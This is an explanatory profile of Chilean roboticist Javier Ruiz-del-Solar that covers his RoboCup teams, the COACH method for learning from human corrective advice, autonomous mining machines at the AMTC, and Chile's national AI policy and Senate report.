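# Javier Ruiz-del-Solar on AI development and policy in Chile

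## Robot football and learning from human correction, 1997 to 2018

Javier Ruiz-del-Solar is a professor of electrical engineering at the Universidad de Chile, in Santiago, who works on mobile robots and computer vision. (Some of his papers spell the name Ruiz del Solar.) He started the university's robot football teams, helped develop a method for people to teach a robot by correcting it, and later became director of the university's Advanced Mining Technology Center (AMTC). Mining is Chile's main industry, so his work there bears on how the country adopts automation and artificial intelligence, a subject he has discussed publicly.

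He earned two degrees in electrical engineering at the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, in 1991 and 1992, and a doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin in 1997. His profile at ANID, Chile's national research agency, lists him as working at the Universidad de Chile from 1998, and as full professor and executive director of the AMTC. The profile's latest entries are from 2019, so it can't confirm that he still holds those posts in 2026. His undated page at the Universidad de Chile lists the same two posts. His early research was on images, mostly faces and textures, and he later moved into robotics through robot football.

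### RoboCup and the Chilean teams

RoboCup is an international robotics competition that grew out of a 1997 proposal to use football as a test for autonomous machines. Computers won at chess, which had once looked like a key to human intelligence, by sheer calculation. Football also requires a robot to see, work out where it is, decide quickly and cooperate, all with an opponent in the way. Ferrein, Schiffer and colleagues (2016), in *Why it is harder to run RoboCup in South Africa*, count over 2,000 participants from more than 30 countries at the 2015 event in Hefei, China, which awarded titles in 12 leagues. Several of those leagues are for rescue, household and factory robots instead of football. The official ambition is to beat the human world champions by 2050. Manuela Veloso, in her introduction to Burkhard (2004), says the organisers meant this as "an audacious challenge" and not as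 an exact scientific goal. They wanted the research that people would do on the way.

Ruiz-del-Solar came to robot football through the first Latin American student robotics contest of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, which he chaired in Santiago in November 2002. La Tercera's preview, *Estudiantes crean sus propios robots para competir en carreras de obstáculos* (2002), gave the number of teams as 30. His research group formed as a result of the contest, according to *UChile1 Team Description Paper*, which Ruiz-del-Solar, Zagal and colleagues wrote as their application to play at RoboCup 2003. They said they were applying because contests had already helped them interest students and advance research, and because they wanted groups of real robots on which to test machine learning. They also thought South America should have a team there, since football is by far the continent's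 most popular sport.

The choice of league probably mattered a good deal, because every team in the four-legged league used the same robot, Sony's AIBO dog. Nobody had to design a machine, so the teams competed on software. Fifteen students divided the work. One group collected the rules and whatever source code they could find, another built a pitch, and a third bought the dogs. After about 25 days they could start on the algorithms.

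Their program had four parts: vision, localisation, strategy and movement. A calibration of about 15 minutes fixed which camera values counted as orange, cyan or yellow, and rules then identified coloured blobs as a ball, a goal or a landmark. A decision tree determined what each player did about the ball. Each player also had a zone of the field. If the ball lay outside the nearest dog's zone, that dog might leave it alone, and then no dog went for it. A second program, running on the goalkeeper, checked for such deadlocks and redrew the zones.

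The group played in the four-legged league from 2003, and in 2007 it added humanoids and the @Home league for household robots. Its best early results came in @Home. Its service robot Bender won the @Home Innovation Award in 2007 and 2008 (Ruiz-del-Solar, Parra and colleagues, 2009, *UChile RoadRunners 2009 Team Description Paper*), and the team came fifth in 2010 (Ruiz-del-Solar, Correa and colleagues, 2011, *UChile HomeBreakers 2011 Team Description Paper*). UChile Robotics' own record lists only "Hardware failure" for Bender in 2017.

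In football, the group moved on to the Nao, a small humanoid that replaced the AIBO in what is now the Standard Platform League. The Universidad de Chile's *Laboratorio de Robótica* lists seven of them among the laboratory's equipment. The group completely restructured the team because of poor results in 2012. *Team Description Paper 2017* (2017) reports that the team then reached the top twelve in 2013 and finished fourth every year from 2014 to 2016. Those fourth places are still its best results in RoboCup's table for the Nao years, 2008 to 2025, in which the German team B-Human has 12 titles. A newer @Home team, using the commercial robot Pepper, rose from fifth of seven in 2017 to third of nine in 2018 and second of nine in 2019, according to UChile Robotics' *UChile Peppers Team*. Between 2003 and 2018, the group also published 46 papers at RoboCup's research symposia.

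### The case for contests

After a single contest, and before his team had played at a RoboCup world championship, Ruiz-del-Solar argued that contests can foster robotics research in developing countries. *How Contests Can Foster the Research Activities on Robotics in Developing Countries* (Ruiz-del-Solar and Zagal, 2003), written with his doctoral student Juan Cristóbal Zagal, took Chile as its case study. The group's team papers summarize the reasoning. A contest supplies a standard problem, so a new laboratory does not have to invent one, and the problem is wide enough that many techniques have to work together in one machine. Because other groups work on the same problem, a laboratory far from the main centres can find out how good its technology is and trade knowledge with people it would not otherwise meet. The papers also note that students like contests.

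A contest took place in November 2002. By the following spring, Chile had a research group with two football teams and 15 students on the AIBO team alone. A doctoral thesis and a master's thesis, both in progress, used legged robots and football as their test. The second Latin American contest, in Brazil, was already in preparation.

This is decent evidence that a contest can start a research group, but not for any stronger claim. The group's founder had also organised the contest, created the IEEE's Latin American robotics council, and set up a university laboratory with a robotics section, so it is hard to separate the contest's effect from his. Nobody compared the department with a similar one that had put the same money and student hours into something else. A single success also doesn't show how often contests fail to produce a research group.

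Ferrein and colleagues, who cite the Chilean case, spent nearly ten years trying to establish RoboCup in South Africa. With seed money from the German and South African governments, four universities set out to build small wheeled robots for the small-size league. None of the four teams reached an international competition. The University of Cape Town's robot could drive and handle the ball, but the team had no high-level control system and no follow-up project to build one. A joint team from Cape Town, Aachen and Graz used Nao robots instead and played in three international competitions, on less than a quarter of the estimated budget of Cape Town's small-size project.

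The joint team's partners in Germany and Austria were experienced, so the comparison is imperfect. But like the Chileans, the joint team had bought ready-made robots, while the teams that failed had tried to build their own. This suggests a narrower claim, that a contest helps a new group when the group can buy its robots and spend its effort on the software. Steady funding also seems to matter. The Aachen football team, which produced 17 research articles and 13 master's theses, ran for ten years on a grant from the German research foundation.

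Ruiz-del-Solar's second way of building capacity was aimed at children and started earlier than the contests, which recruit people already studying engineering. From 2000 his department ran practical robotics courses for children, based mostly on ideas from the United States. Ruiz del Solar and Avilés (2004), in *Robotics Courses for Children as a Motivation Tool*, reported that more than 700 children and 90 schoolteachers had taken part, and several Chilean schools and institutions were adopting the model. Ruiz del Solar (2010), in *Robotics-Centered Outreach Activities*, reported that a wider programme had reached over 3,000 schoolchildren. In that programme, social robots also appeared before school audiences as keynote speakers. He said openly that the purpose was to attract students to his own department.

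The attendance figures are impressive for one department, but the 2004 paper describes its assessment data as preliminary, and attendance does not show whether the courses produced engineers. Finding that out would mean following the children for about ten years and comparing them with classmates who did not attend. Ruiz-del-Solar's broader reason for the work does not depend on enrolment. In *Robots de servicios una realidad a mediano plazo*, an undated interview with the faculty's magazine at the Universidad de Chile, he argued that robotics teaches electronics, programming, control and AI together, all of it useful in other fields, and that it lets Chileans show they can develop new technology.

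### UCHILSIM and the cost of experience

A robot that learns by trial and error needs many trials, which take time on a real machine. It can practise in a simulator instead, but simulators always get something wrong, such as the friction between paw and carpet, so a gait that works in simulation may fail on the pitch. Roboticists call this the reality gap. In their 2003 application, the Chilean team planned to learn from real games and keep simulation to a minimum. Within about a year, they had largely reversed this plan. The paper *UCHILSIM* (Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2005) presented a detailed simulator of the four-legged league and won the Engineering Challenge Award at RoboCup 2004.

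UCHILSIM represents the AIBO as rigid blocks and spheres connected by joints and motors. It computes the forces and collisions at every step, and it can draw the image the dog's camera would take. After some changes to the code, the team's whole football program could run inside it.

Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar used the simulator in a procedure they called Back to Reality, which has three learning processes. The robot's controller learns in simulation, where trials are easy to run, and also on the real robot. The simulator learns through an algorithm that runs the same behaviour in simulation and in reality, compares the two scores, and alters the simulator's parameters to reduce the difference.

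Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar tested the method on walking, because fast teams tend to win. They scored each gait by its speed in centimetres per second over 20-second trials. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the old ones, started from a gait the team had tuned by hand and searched widely in the simulator, UCHILSIM. The team then ran the successful gaits on the real robot dog, and a second genetic search used their real speeds to retune the simulator. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning method, which learns from a numerical reward, made small changes to the best gait on the real robot. The two researchers reported considerably better gaits as a result.

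The tool soon fell out of use. In an overview of robot simulators, Friedmann, Petersen and von Stryk (2007) described it as limited in scope and tied to the four-legged league, which was about to stop using the AIBO. But the idea of checking a simulator against the real robot and adjusting it does not depend on any particular robot.

### Learning from corrective advice

A simulator replaces real trials, but a person watching the robot can also reduce the number it needs by pointing out its mistakes. In the simplest version, the person answers each of the robot's actions with a yes or a no, as in the TAMER method described in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The observer only has to recognise a bad result, not know the solution. This feedback is less helpful when the action is a quantity, such as a force or a steering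 angle, because a "no" rules out one value and leaves all the others open.

Ruiz-del-Solar and his doctoral student Carlos Celemín proposed a different signal in 2015, and Celemín's thesis on it followed in 2018. In their method, the teacher advises the learner to do more or less of something, rather than showing it the right action or scoring the wrong one. They called the method COACH, for "corrective advice communicated by humans". An unrelated method, convergent actor-critic by humans, has the same acronym but uses positive and negative verdicts. The intended teachers are people without expertise, according to *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback*, the main article on Ruiz-del-Solar and Celemín's method.

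The algorithm is short. Write $s$ for the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\phi(s)$ for a list of numbers that describe that state, the features. The policy, which is the rule that picks the action, multiplies the features by adjustable weights $\theta$:

$$a = \theta\,\phi(s)$$

The teacher's signal $h$ is $+1$ for "increase", $-1$ for "decrease" and $0$ for silence. When the teacher is silent, nothing changes. Otherwise the assumed error is $h \cdot e$, where $h$ gives the direction and $e$ is a constant the designer chooses to set the basic size.

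A fixed size would be crude, because some corrections should be large and others small, and the teacher has only two buttons. COACH gets the size from the teacher's history. It keeps a second set of weights, $\psi$, which predicts what the teacher will advise in a given state:

$$H(s) = \psi^{T}\phi(s), \qquad \Delta\psi = \beta\,\bigl(h - H(s)\bigr)\,\phi(s)$$

Here $\beta$ is the speed at which this model of the human learns. If the teacher keeps pressing "increase" in similar states, $H$ moves towards $+1$. If the teacher goes back and forth, $H$ stays near zero. The size of $H$ then sets the learning rate $\alpha$ for the policy:

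$$\alpha(s) = |H(s)| + c, \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha(s)\,\phi(s)\,h\,e$$

The steps grow when the advice stays in one direction, because the action is probably far off, and shrink when the advice alternates, because the action is probably nearly right. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) includes a constant $c$ that guarantees a minimum step, while *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) gives the same algorithm without it.

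As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot pushes a cart, the features are $\phi = (1,\ 0.5)$ and the policy weights are $\theta = (0.2,\ 0.4)$. The push is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The teacher thinks this is too weak and presses "increase", so $h = +1$. Suppose the model of the teacher currently predicts $H = 0.3$, and let $\beta = 0.4$, $c = 0.15$ and $e = 0.5$.

The model's weights change first, by $0.4 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.28$ times the features, which raises $H$ from 0.3 to 0.65. The learning rate is then $0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8$. The policy weights change by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ times the features, or $(0.4,\ 0.2)$, and become $(0.6,\ 0.6)$. In the same state, the robot now pushes with $0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9$.

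If the teacher gave a second "increase", the push would rise by about 0.61, more than the 0.5 of the first correction. If the teacher chose "decrease" instead, it would fall by only about 0.20, because the reversal pulls $H$ back towards zero. The teacher can therefore make both coarse and fine adjustments with two buttons. People react late, so a correction may refer to an action the robot has already finished. The formulas leave this out, but COACH has a separate mechanism that assigns the advice to the right moment.

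Celemín and Ruiz-del-Solar tested COACH on four standard learning problems, comparing it with other interactive methods, classical reinforcement learning and human operators. They showed that it worked on tasks including balancing a pole on a moving cart and balancing a bicycle. COACH beat some of the agents that learned alone and some of those that learned from human evaluations. People who could not steer the system properly by remote control could still teach it to perform well.

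 Pushing a cart correctly from moment to moment takes skill and fast hands. Seeing that the last push was too weak takes much less.

The robot changes its behavior only when the teacher corrects it, and it has no reward of its own to check the advice against, so a correction in the wrong direction teaches it the wrong thing. The early policies relied on a short list of features, and up to 2018 corrective feedback had worked only on problems where a few numbers describe the state, whereas a camera image has many thousands.

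*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed that problem with a version called D-COACH, which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Rodrigo Pérez wrote a master's thesis on the same subject under Ruiz-del-Solar. When the input is an image, the layers that process it learn beforehand, without the teacher, to compress it into a small set of numbers, so the teacher, whose patience is limited, only has to correct the robot's behaviour. When an action has several dimensions, such as speed and steering, correcting one normally leaves the others unchanged, but the designer can link them if the task requires it.

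Other extensions by 2019 included a version using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, and a hybrid in which the teacher's corrections guided a robot's trial-and-error search. Much of robot learning has since moved to large neural networks that learn from recorded demonstrations, often by an operator controlling the robot. Corrective advice was most useful with people who could not do the task themselves and so could not provide such demonstrations.

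## Mining automation and the slow adoption of AI, 2009 to 2026

The AMTC began in March 2009 under a centres-of-excellence programme run by CONICYT, the state research agency that preceded ANID. It studies ore deposits, mine planning, mineral processing, water and the environment, and automation, which is Ruiz-del-Solar's subject. Ruiz del Solar's July 2019 slides, *Tecnología para la minería hecha en Chile*, put the centre's 2018 research budget at US$8 million. Industry supplied 39% of the centre's funding, the state's core grant 36% and competitive grants 25%. In its first ten years, the centre carried out 109 projects with mining companies and 67 with their suppliers.

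Gecamin's *Preliminary Technical Program* (2026), for a mining technology conference that Ruiz-del-Solar co-organised in August 2026, still lists him as the centre's executive director. He therefore has an interest in what mines buy when he talks about what they should buy, because the centre develops and licenses such technology.

### Loading ore without a driver

A load-haul-dump machine, or LHD, is a low loader that scoops up broken ore in an underground mine, carries it away and tips it out. Codelco, Chile's state copper company, put the first semi-autonomous LHDs into production at its El Teniente mine in 2004. They drive and dump by themselves, but a person fills the bucket by remote control. According to Ruiz-del-Solar's *The Road to the Mine of the Future* (2025), this is still the commercial standard more than twenty years later. An independent paper, *Continuous control of an underground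 loader using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), also describes loading as the part that still needed a human.

A rock pile, unlike a tunnel wall, changes with every scoop. Dust and darkness also make it hard to use cameras, according to a CIM Magazine article on loading trials by the manufacturer Atlas Copco. Nobody can model the forces between bucket and rock well enough to calculate the right movement in advance. Moisture makes the rock stick together, and in some mines a column of broken rock presses down on the pile. The pile may also contain boulders, and an operator who sees one may stop trying to fill the bucket and take only the boulder.

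The AMTC's system copies what operators do. It divides the job into six steps:

1. Find the pile and check that it is fit for loading. The main sensors are lidars, which measure distance with laser light.
2. Line the machine up so that driving forward will end in the pile.
3. Lower the bucket and accelerate until the machine detects the collision.
4. Dig.
5. Reverse out and shake the bucket.
6. Estimate the weight of the load.

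*Autonomous loading system for load-haul-dump (LHD) machines used in underground mining* (Tampier Cotoras, 2021) describes a system that tilts the bucket intermittently to work it into the rock and lifts the boom when the wheels skid or are about to. The system uses lidar and the machine's internal measurements to detect when the wheels are turning without the machine moving a matching distance.

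An operator takes over in two situations. If the machine can't find the rock pile or line itself up, the operator parks it in front of the pile and the controller resumes. If charging, digging or reversing fails, the operator finishes the manoeuvre and hands the machine back to the controller for weighing.

The first trial lasted six months, in a copper mine in northern Chile, on a German-built GHH loader with an 11-tonne bucket. It covered everything from the charge onwards, and the team checked the pile-finding software later on recorded data. The machine completed 30 full loads in 81 attempts, seven of which failed because it registered a collision too early, and it filled the bucket to 90% on average. Ruiz-del-Solar reports an average of 3.6 attempts per load, but 81 divided by 30 is 2.7. Professional operators in that mine needed two or three attempts, so the machine matched them on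 this measure if the average was 2.7 but was clearly slower if it was 3.6. Tampier Cotoras also gives between three and four, so the higher figure is probably the better one.

The second trial, also six months long, tested all the steps in a German room-and-pillar potash mine, where miners leave columns of ore to hold up the roof and the piles vary a lot. The version described in *Autonomous detection and loading of ore piles with load-haul-dump machines* detects every pile in real time and works out where to dig into each one. In the reported comparison, the machine completed seven of eight loads and aborted the other with an alarm while reversing. Its average load was 11.3 tonnes, 79% of an expert's average in the same place.

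Eight loads are too few to establish how reliable the system is, since a true success rate of either 50% or 99% could produce that result. The article also omits the loading times the team recorded, although mine operators care about tonnes per hour. Still, the team used a full-sized machine in a real mine, which most research in the field has not done. One exception is *Admittance Control for Robotic Loading*, in which Dobson, Marshall and Larsson tested a different controller on a 14-tonne Atlas Copco loader and a 1-tonne loader. It raised the smaller machine's payload by 18%, though with a drawback.

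Ruiz-del-Solar wrote in 2025 that simulation was "highly unlikely" to reproduce the digging forces accurately, so a digging method had to be developed in real conditions. But in *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), his own group trained a controller entirely in simulation, and it then filled the bucket of a scaled-down loader to between 71% and 94%. This result makes his statement look too strong, though he may still be right about mines, because the small test pile had no column of wet rock on top of it.

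### Breaking rocks with 68 minutes of data

Rocks too big for the ore pass, the shaft down to the next level, get stuck on a steel grate at the top. A fixed hydraulic arm with a hammer breaks them. An operator controls the arm with a joystick and CCTV from a control room, often many kilometres from the mine. Each operator looks after several hammers but can move only one at a time. When large rocks cover a grate completely, the loaders can't dump there, so delays in breaking the rocks can hold up the whole mine.

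*Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (Leiva, Canales and colleagues, 2026), which Ruiz-del-Solar co-wrote, describes an attempt to automate the movement of the hammer's arm to a chosen spot. The mines did not want to modify machines already in production, which ruled out most sensors. They also wanted simple discrete commands for each joint instead of smooth ones, so that one control program could serve a fleet of different makes.

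The team measured only the angles of the joints, $q$. From about 68 minutes of recordings of a human operating the arm, they trained a model $f_\theta$ to predict the next set of angles from the recent angles and commands, $a$:

$$\hat{q}_{t+1} = f_\theta(q_{t-k},\dots,q_t,\; a_{t-k},\dots,a_t)$$

Feeding the model's predictions back in as inputs turns it into a simulator, where a reinforcement learning algorithm can train a controller. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar had written the physics for the robot dogs by hand and then corrected it against the real robot, but this model learns the physics from the recordings. The best controller was used on the real machine without adjustment and consistently brought the hammer to within 12 centimetres of its target and 0.08 radians (about five degrees) of the right pitch.

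An error of 12 centimetres is three times the width of the chisel, but Leiva and colleagues consider it good enough, and the rocks are large. A bigger concern is that the machine was a Bobcat mini-excavator rather than a full-sized rock breaker, although its arm has the same joint structure. The group had used it in 2023 for a controller that breaks the rock once the hammer is in position. Moving to a full-sized arm would require new recordings and a new model, and wear and repairs change how an arm responds. The 68 minutes of recordings are encouraging because a mine could feasibly repeat them.

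### How much of a mine is automated?

At a debate in Santiago on digital mining, Ruiz-del-Solar said that companies had automated only five of 61 underground mining processes worldwide, most of them related to transport. The figure comes from BNamericas' *Chile's mining industry way behind in digital transformation*, an undated report that gives no basis for it. It appears to be an early version or a variant of a count that he published with two colleagues in December 2020 and used again in his 2025 article.

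That count covers 59 separate operations in block and panel caving, in which miners undercut a huge body of rock, let it collapse under its own weight and draw off the pieces from below. Six were fully automated somewhere in the world, eight were teleoperated and 45 were manual. The six were ventilation, hauling and dumping by LHD, and haulage by rail, conveyor and truck. Five of them move ore, which fits what he said in Santiago.

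The count supports his main point that people overestimate how far automation has got, but not the broader wording in BNamericas, because it covers only one mining method. It also counts kinds of job rather than tonnes or working hours, so a conveyor that carries a mine's entire output counts the same as a minor preparation task. An operation qualifies if it is automated anywhere, so the count doesn't show how many mines have automated it. A better number for that is one he takes from a 2021 review, which found that about 3% of mobile mining equipment was truly autonomous.

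Both numbers are now several years old. Open-pit mines have automated faster than underground ones. By 2025, several ran driverless haul trucks, and more were adopting autonomous drills. The 2026 conference programme includes a semi-autonomous loader from the Peruvian company Alpayana and a robot that changes drill bits at Codelco's Andina mine. These would be new entries on a list like his, but only a very large number of new entries would change its overall pattern.

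Four of the eight teleoperated operations are LHD loading and the three that use fixed rock breakers, so the AMTC's two best-documented robots do jobs from which mines have already removed the driver. Other work is more dangerous. The 2020 study rated 43 operations as high-risk, and Ruiz-del-Solar says that safety now depends on automating development and support work. The centre has done some of this. ANID lists a project on semi-autonomous charging of explosives, and the 2019 slides list planned work on drilling rigs and blasting equipment. But the trials with published figures are in production, where a faster machine is also more profitable.

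### Why adoption is slow

Ruiz-del-Solar attributes the slow adoption partly to technical limits. A learning system does well on cases like those in its training data and badly on others, and unfamiliar cases keep arising in mines. He compares mines with city streets, where, as of early 2025, driverless cars operated in only a few cities, under human supervision, after billions of dollars of investment. He also compares mining machines with robot vacuum cleaners, which work alone for an hour but need someone to open doors, carry them upstairs, empty them and repair them. A drilling robot needs the same sort of help, often inside the mine.

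For safety, mines keep autonomous machines in closed zones, and under present rules all the driverless loaders on a production level must stop while anyone is there, for instance to free a blockage. Ruiz-del-Solar proposes zones whose boundaries move as the work does. He co-wrote a simulation of a mine with 16 production tunnels, in which this approach cut the time lost to interference from 24% to between 5% and 7% and raised production by 35% to 47%. No mine had tried it at the time of the article, and he says that sensor failures and human error must be addressed first.

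His other reasons are commercial. Manufacturers' machines don't share a standard, and contracts often forbid anyone else to touch the equipment, so a research centre with a better algorithm has nowhere to install it. Others at the Santiago debate agreed about standards. Juan Jara of Fundación Chile, a non-profit technology organisation, said that a mine with one brand of driverless truck also had to buy that brand's dispatch system. Gonzalo Restini, an equipment maker, blamed the mines, saying that mining "talks the most about innovation and does the least."

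Ruiz-del-Solar nevertheless thinks that Chile can make its own mining technology. *Development and testing of autonomous mining equipment in underground mines* (Mascaró, Parra-Tsunekawa et al., 2020), which he co-wrote, argues that demand for cheaper and more flexible automation has given suppliers and research centres an opportunity. In his 2019 slides, he added that suppliers have to turn prototypes into products and that medium-sized mines are good places for testing. He doubted that a start-up with 200 million pesos and two years could solve every big mining problem, and he defended medium- and long-term research. He also gave his "very personal opinion" that Chileans want mining not only to earn dollars but also to be safer and do less environmental damage.

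The loader's history supports his point about the two years. Its roadmap lists a proof of concept in 2014, industrial tests in 2017 and 2018, and the final stage of technical readiness at about 2019, when a manufacturer and a supplier were negotiating licences. In 2025 he wrote that no commercial system could yet load autonomously in block caving mines, and that his team had been tuning theirs since November 2024 to meet a customer's production target. The work has taken ten years, with state funding throughout, and covers one of the 59 operations. Whether the system counts as a success for Chilean technology depends on whether the customer buys it.

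### The 2022 forecast

At 8SAT2022, a seminar organised by Codelco and a Chilean IT trade association, Ruiz-del-Solar described the digital technology that mines would need over the next 20 years. According to an AMTC text published by Mediabanco, he expected mostly existing technology that few mines used. He named 5G networks, mainly for their shorter delay; three-dimensional lidar from driverless cars; and "event cameras", which transmit only the pixels that have changed. He also expected more digital twins, computer models that follow a real process through live data.

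There is little evidence so far to test the 20-year forecast, which is four years old. Ruiz-del-Solar's own machines fit the part about sensors. The Chilean loader used two flat-scanning lidars, and the German one added a three-dimensional unit. Fast networks have been slower to arrive. In 2025 he still listed them among the things mines needed before people and machines could work together. None of the seven titles on networks in the 2026 conference programme mentions 5G, and one is about WiFi and optical fibre in an underground mine. The programme does include digital twins.

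AI is the largest subject at the conference, with 44 of the 162 abstracts that Gecamin had received by early July. Almost all of the 44 are about software that predicts, inspects or advises, such as forecasting equipment failures or measuring rock size from images. Only one title mentions a robot, a four-legged one that inspects conveyor belts. The titles suggest that mines are adopting AI mainly in control rooms and maintenance shops, where a mistake does less damage than it would when driving a loader, although titles of talks don't measure adoption.

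In his 2022 list, he mentioned AI only briefly, saying it could use an augmented-reality headset to guide a worker who does not know how to repair a machine. This prediction has proved more accurate than the one about 5G, since the 2026 programme includes a talk on AI that gives maintenance staff access to technical knowledge, and others on chatbots and software agents.

### Assisted teleoperation and miners' jobs

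He also predicted in 2022 that mines would use more assisted teleoperation, in which the human operator steps in only in particular cases. In the 2025 article he defined his terms more exactly, and what he had described in 2022 is now closer to what he calls shared autonomy. He writes the order that a machine receives at time $t$ as a combination of the human's order $u_h$ and the automatic system's order $u_a$, which depends on the context $c$:

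$$u(t) = h_c\bigl(u_h(t),\,u_a(t),\,t\bigr)$$

| Mode | Orders the machine follows |
|---|---|
| Plain teleoperation | The human's |
| Semi-autonomy | The human's for some tasks, the system's for others |
| Assisted teleoperation | A mixture, by rules from the designer |
| Shared autonomy | A mixture that the system itself controls |
| Full autonomy | The system's |

The AMTC loader belongs in the fourth row because its controller determines when to call for help. Ruiz-del-Solar adds a safeguard that lets a human supervisor take full control at any time if they see unsafe or incorrect behaviour.

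This design is sensible, but his own argument about unfamiliar cases points to a weakness, which is that the controller has to detect when something is wrong. A stuck bucket is easy to detect. A sensor misreading, as in the seven false collisions in Chile, is harder, and a controller that learned its behaviour may not signal that a situation is new to it. The supervisor is then the only protection, but is watching several machines, most of which are working normally.

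Suppose, for illustration, that one person looks after ten loaders, each of which fills its bucket ten times an hour. If one load in eight needs help, as in the German trial, there will be 12 or 13 calls an hour, or one about every five minutes, and two machines will sometimes need help at once. If the failure rate falls to one in 200, there will be one call every two hours, and the person who answers it will have had little practice. Ruiz-del-Solar warns about mental fatigue from augmented-reality displays and says that designers must always consider human factors, but he doesn't discuss this loss of practice. His loading procedure also has no step in which the machine learns from the operator's help, although he had spent years working on robots that learn from human correction.

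Ruiz-del-Solar says that automating a job moves people from the dangerous area to a safer one but does not remove them from the mine altogether, because somebody still has to inspect the site, bring the machine and its supplies, and check the result. He also says that displays that guide workers through unfamiliar tasks would make them more versatile, so a mine would need fewer people on site. He presents this as a gain in safety and does not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

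Automation would presumably mean fewer jobs for drivers, because a mine that pays for a system in which one operator serves many loaders will not want to keep one operator for each. The safety argument is still strong. Six miners died in a collapse at El Teniente shortly before DF MAS published its newspaper supplement *Día del Minero y la Minera 2025* in August 2025. The supplement cites a projection that at least 2,500 of the 12,500 workers mining will need over the next decade must have technological skills. In it, Pablo Lobos, a training manager, argues for retraining the existing workforce as well as hiring younger people. Ruiz-del-Solar lists a trained workforce among the conditions for his plan, but he doesn't say who should pay for the training.

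## Robot ethics, national AI policy and the AI bill, 2010 to 2026

Ruiz-del-Solar's one known publication on robot ethics is *Additional elements on the use of robots for childcare* (2010), a four-page comment in the journal *Interaction Studies*. It is probably a reply to Noel and Amanda Sharkey's "The crying shame of robot nannies", which the same journal published that year and which the comment's PhilArchive entry lists as a related work. His title suggests that he was adding to an existing discussion, but it doesn't show which side he took.

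He had a professional interest in the question because his group built household robots and had social robots give talks at schools, though giving a talk is very different from looking after a child.

Ruiz-del-Solar is not known to have commented publicly on the AI bill, AI regulation in general or generative AI. The closest he has come is proposing, in his writing on mines, a change to the safety rules for driverless loaders. Chile's national AI policy still affects his field because it deals with research, technology transfer and retraining, and the bill now in Congress explicitly covers robotics.

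### The Senate report of 2019

In September 2019, a Chilean Senate committee chaired by Guido Girardi called for a national AI strategy in the report *Inteligencia artificial para Chile*. The senators had convened 12 specialists, mostly university professors, and the report draws on the strategies of eight countries. Its four pillars for AI are trained people and basic science, research on AI itself, applications, and attention to the effects on democracy, law and work. It lists mining, banking and retail among the industries that could apply AI.

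Ruiz-del-Solar had already run into several of the weaknesses that the committee found. Schools had no general programme for teaching AI. Almost twenty years after his department began its own courses for children, only a few pupils here and there built and programmed robots from LEGO or Arduino circuit boards.

The committee also thought Chile assessed AI research badly. The field publishes mainly at leading conferences, where authors get a decision within months, while journals can take years. An assessment system built around journals gives little credit for conference work, such as the papers by Ruiz-del-Solar's group at RoboCup's symposia.

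Another complaint was that many start-ups only applied existing AI, and some reproduced what foreign suppliers already sold. The AMTC's loading system is a counterexample, though its slow progress towards the market shows why a start-up might prefer to copy.

The committee expected AI to replace workers at different speeds in different sectors, and it wanted a strategy that would work out the timing and plan retraining to match. Ruiz-del-Solar's later count of automated mining operations is a start for one industry, but it covers only existing automation, and planning retraining also requires estimates of when workers will be replaced.

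The report also sets out principles that Chile had endorsed from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One is that AI systems should have safeguards, such as letting a human intervene when necessary. Ruiz-del-Solar's view that a supervisor must be able to take over a mining machine at any time fits this principle well. But he presented it as a rule for designing machines, so it is weak evidence that he supported a law.

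### The national policies of 2021 and 2024

The science ministry had been making the same case inside the government. It had found more than 30 AI projects in public services, some running and some still being designed, and President Sebastián Piñera asked it to write a policy. The official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2021), published the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* by decree on 3 December 2021.

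More than 1,300 people answered the ministry's first call for contributions, 400 attended regional meetings, and over 200 people and organisations commented on the draft. The ministry also held 15 online talks, which drew 5,300 people according to the policy's summary and 6,600 according to its main text.

The policy has three parts. The first covers the trained people, computing infrastructure and data that AI requires. The second covers research and adoption, and the third covers ethics, law and social effects. The aim was for Chile to be above the OECD average by 2031, and the most advanced country in AI in Latin America and the Caribbean.

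Progress towards this is hard to measure. The ministry's baseline was a 2020 index of governments' readiness for AI, which ranked Chile 47th in the world and second in Latin America, behind Uruguay. The ministry's updated policy, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), reported that Chile now ranked first in the region. But that ranking came from a different index, which covered research, infrastructure and skills as well as government, and was compiled by CENIA, Chile's own state-funded AI research centre. The two rankings can't be compared, so they don't show that Chile improved.

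Both versions of the policy also repeat a 2018 forecast from the Inter-American Development Bank that, by 2035, AI could add one percentage point to every three of Chile's growth, turning a year of 3% growth into one of 4%. This is hard to reconcile with Ruiz-del-Solar's account of slow adoption in mining, though other industries may adopt AI faster.

CENIA's index also showed that Chile made little use of its plentiful data, lacked its own high-performance computing for AI, and produced few patents and little open-source code. To strengthen the weak link between research and industry, the policy seeks to encourage universities and companies to work together, an approach the AMTC already used. But none of the policy's listed objectives deals with the restrictive equipment contracts that Ruiz-del-Solar blames for part of the delay in mining.

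The ministry counted the start of 5G networks among its achievements since 2021, though a national network doesn't necessarily reach an underground tunnel.

ChatGPT prompted the government to revisit its AI policy. A month after taking office, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, called back the experts behind the first policy and invited some new ones, according to a ministry statement republished by Mediabanco. They discussed how automation could affect Chilean jobs and whether to regulate AI through general principles or more specific laws. Etcheverry, who had sat on the first expert committee, said that in less than three years the focus had moved from developing the technology to its social consequences.

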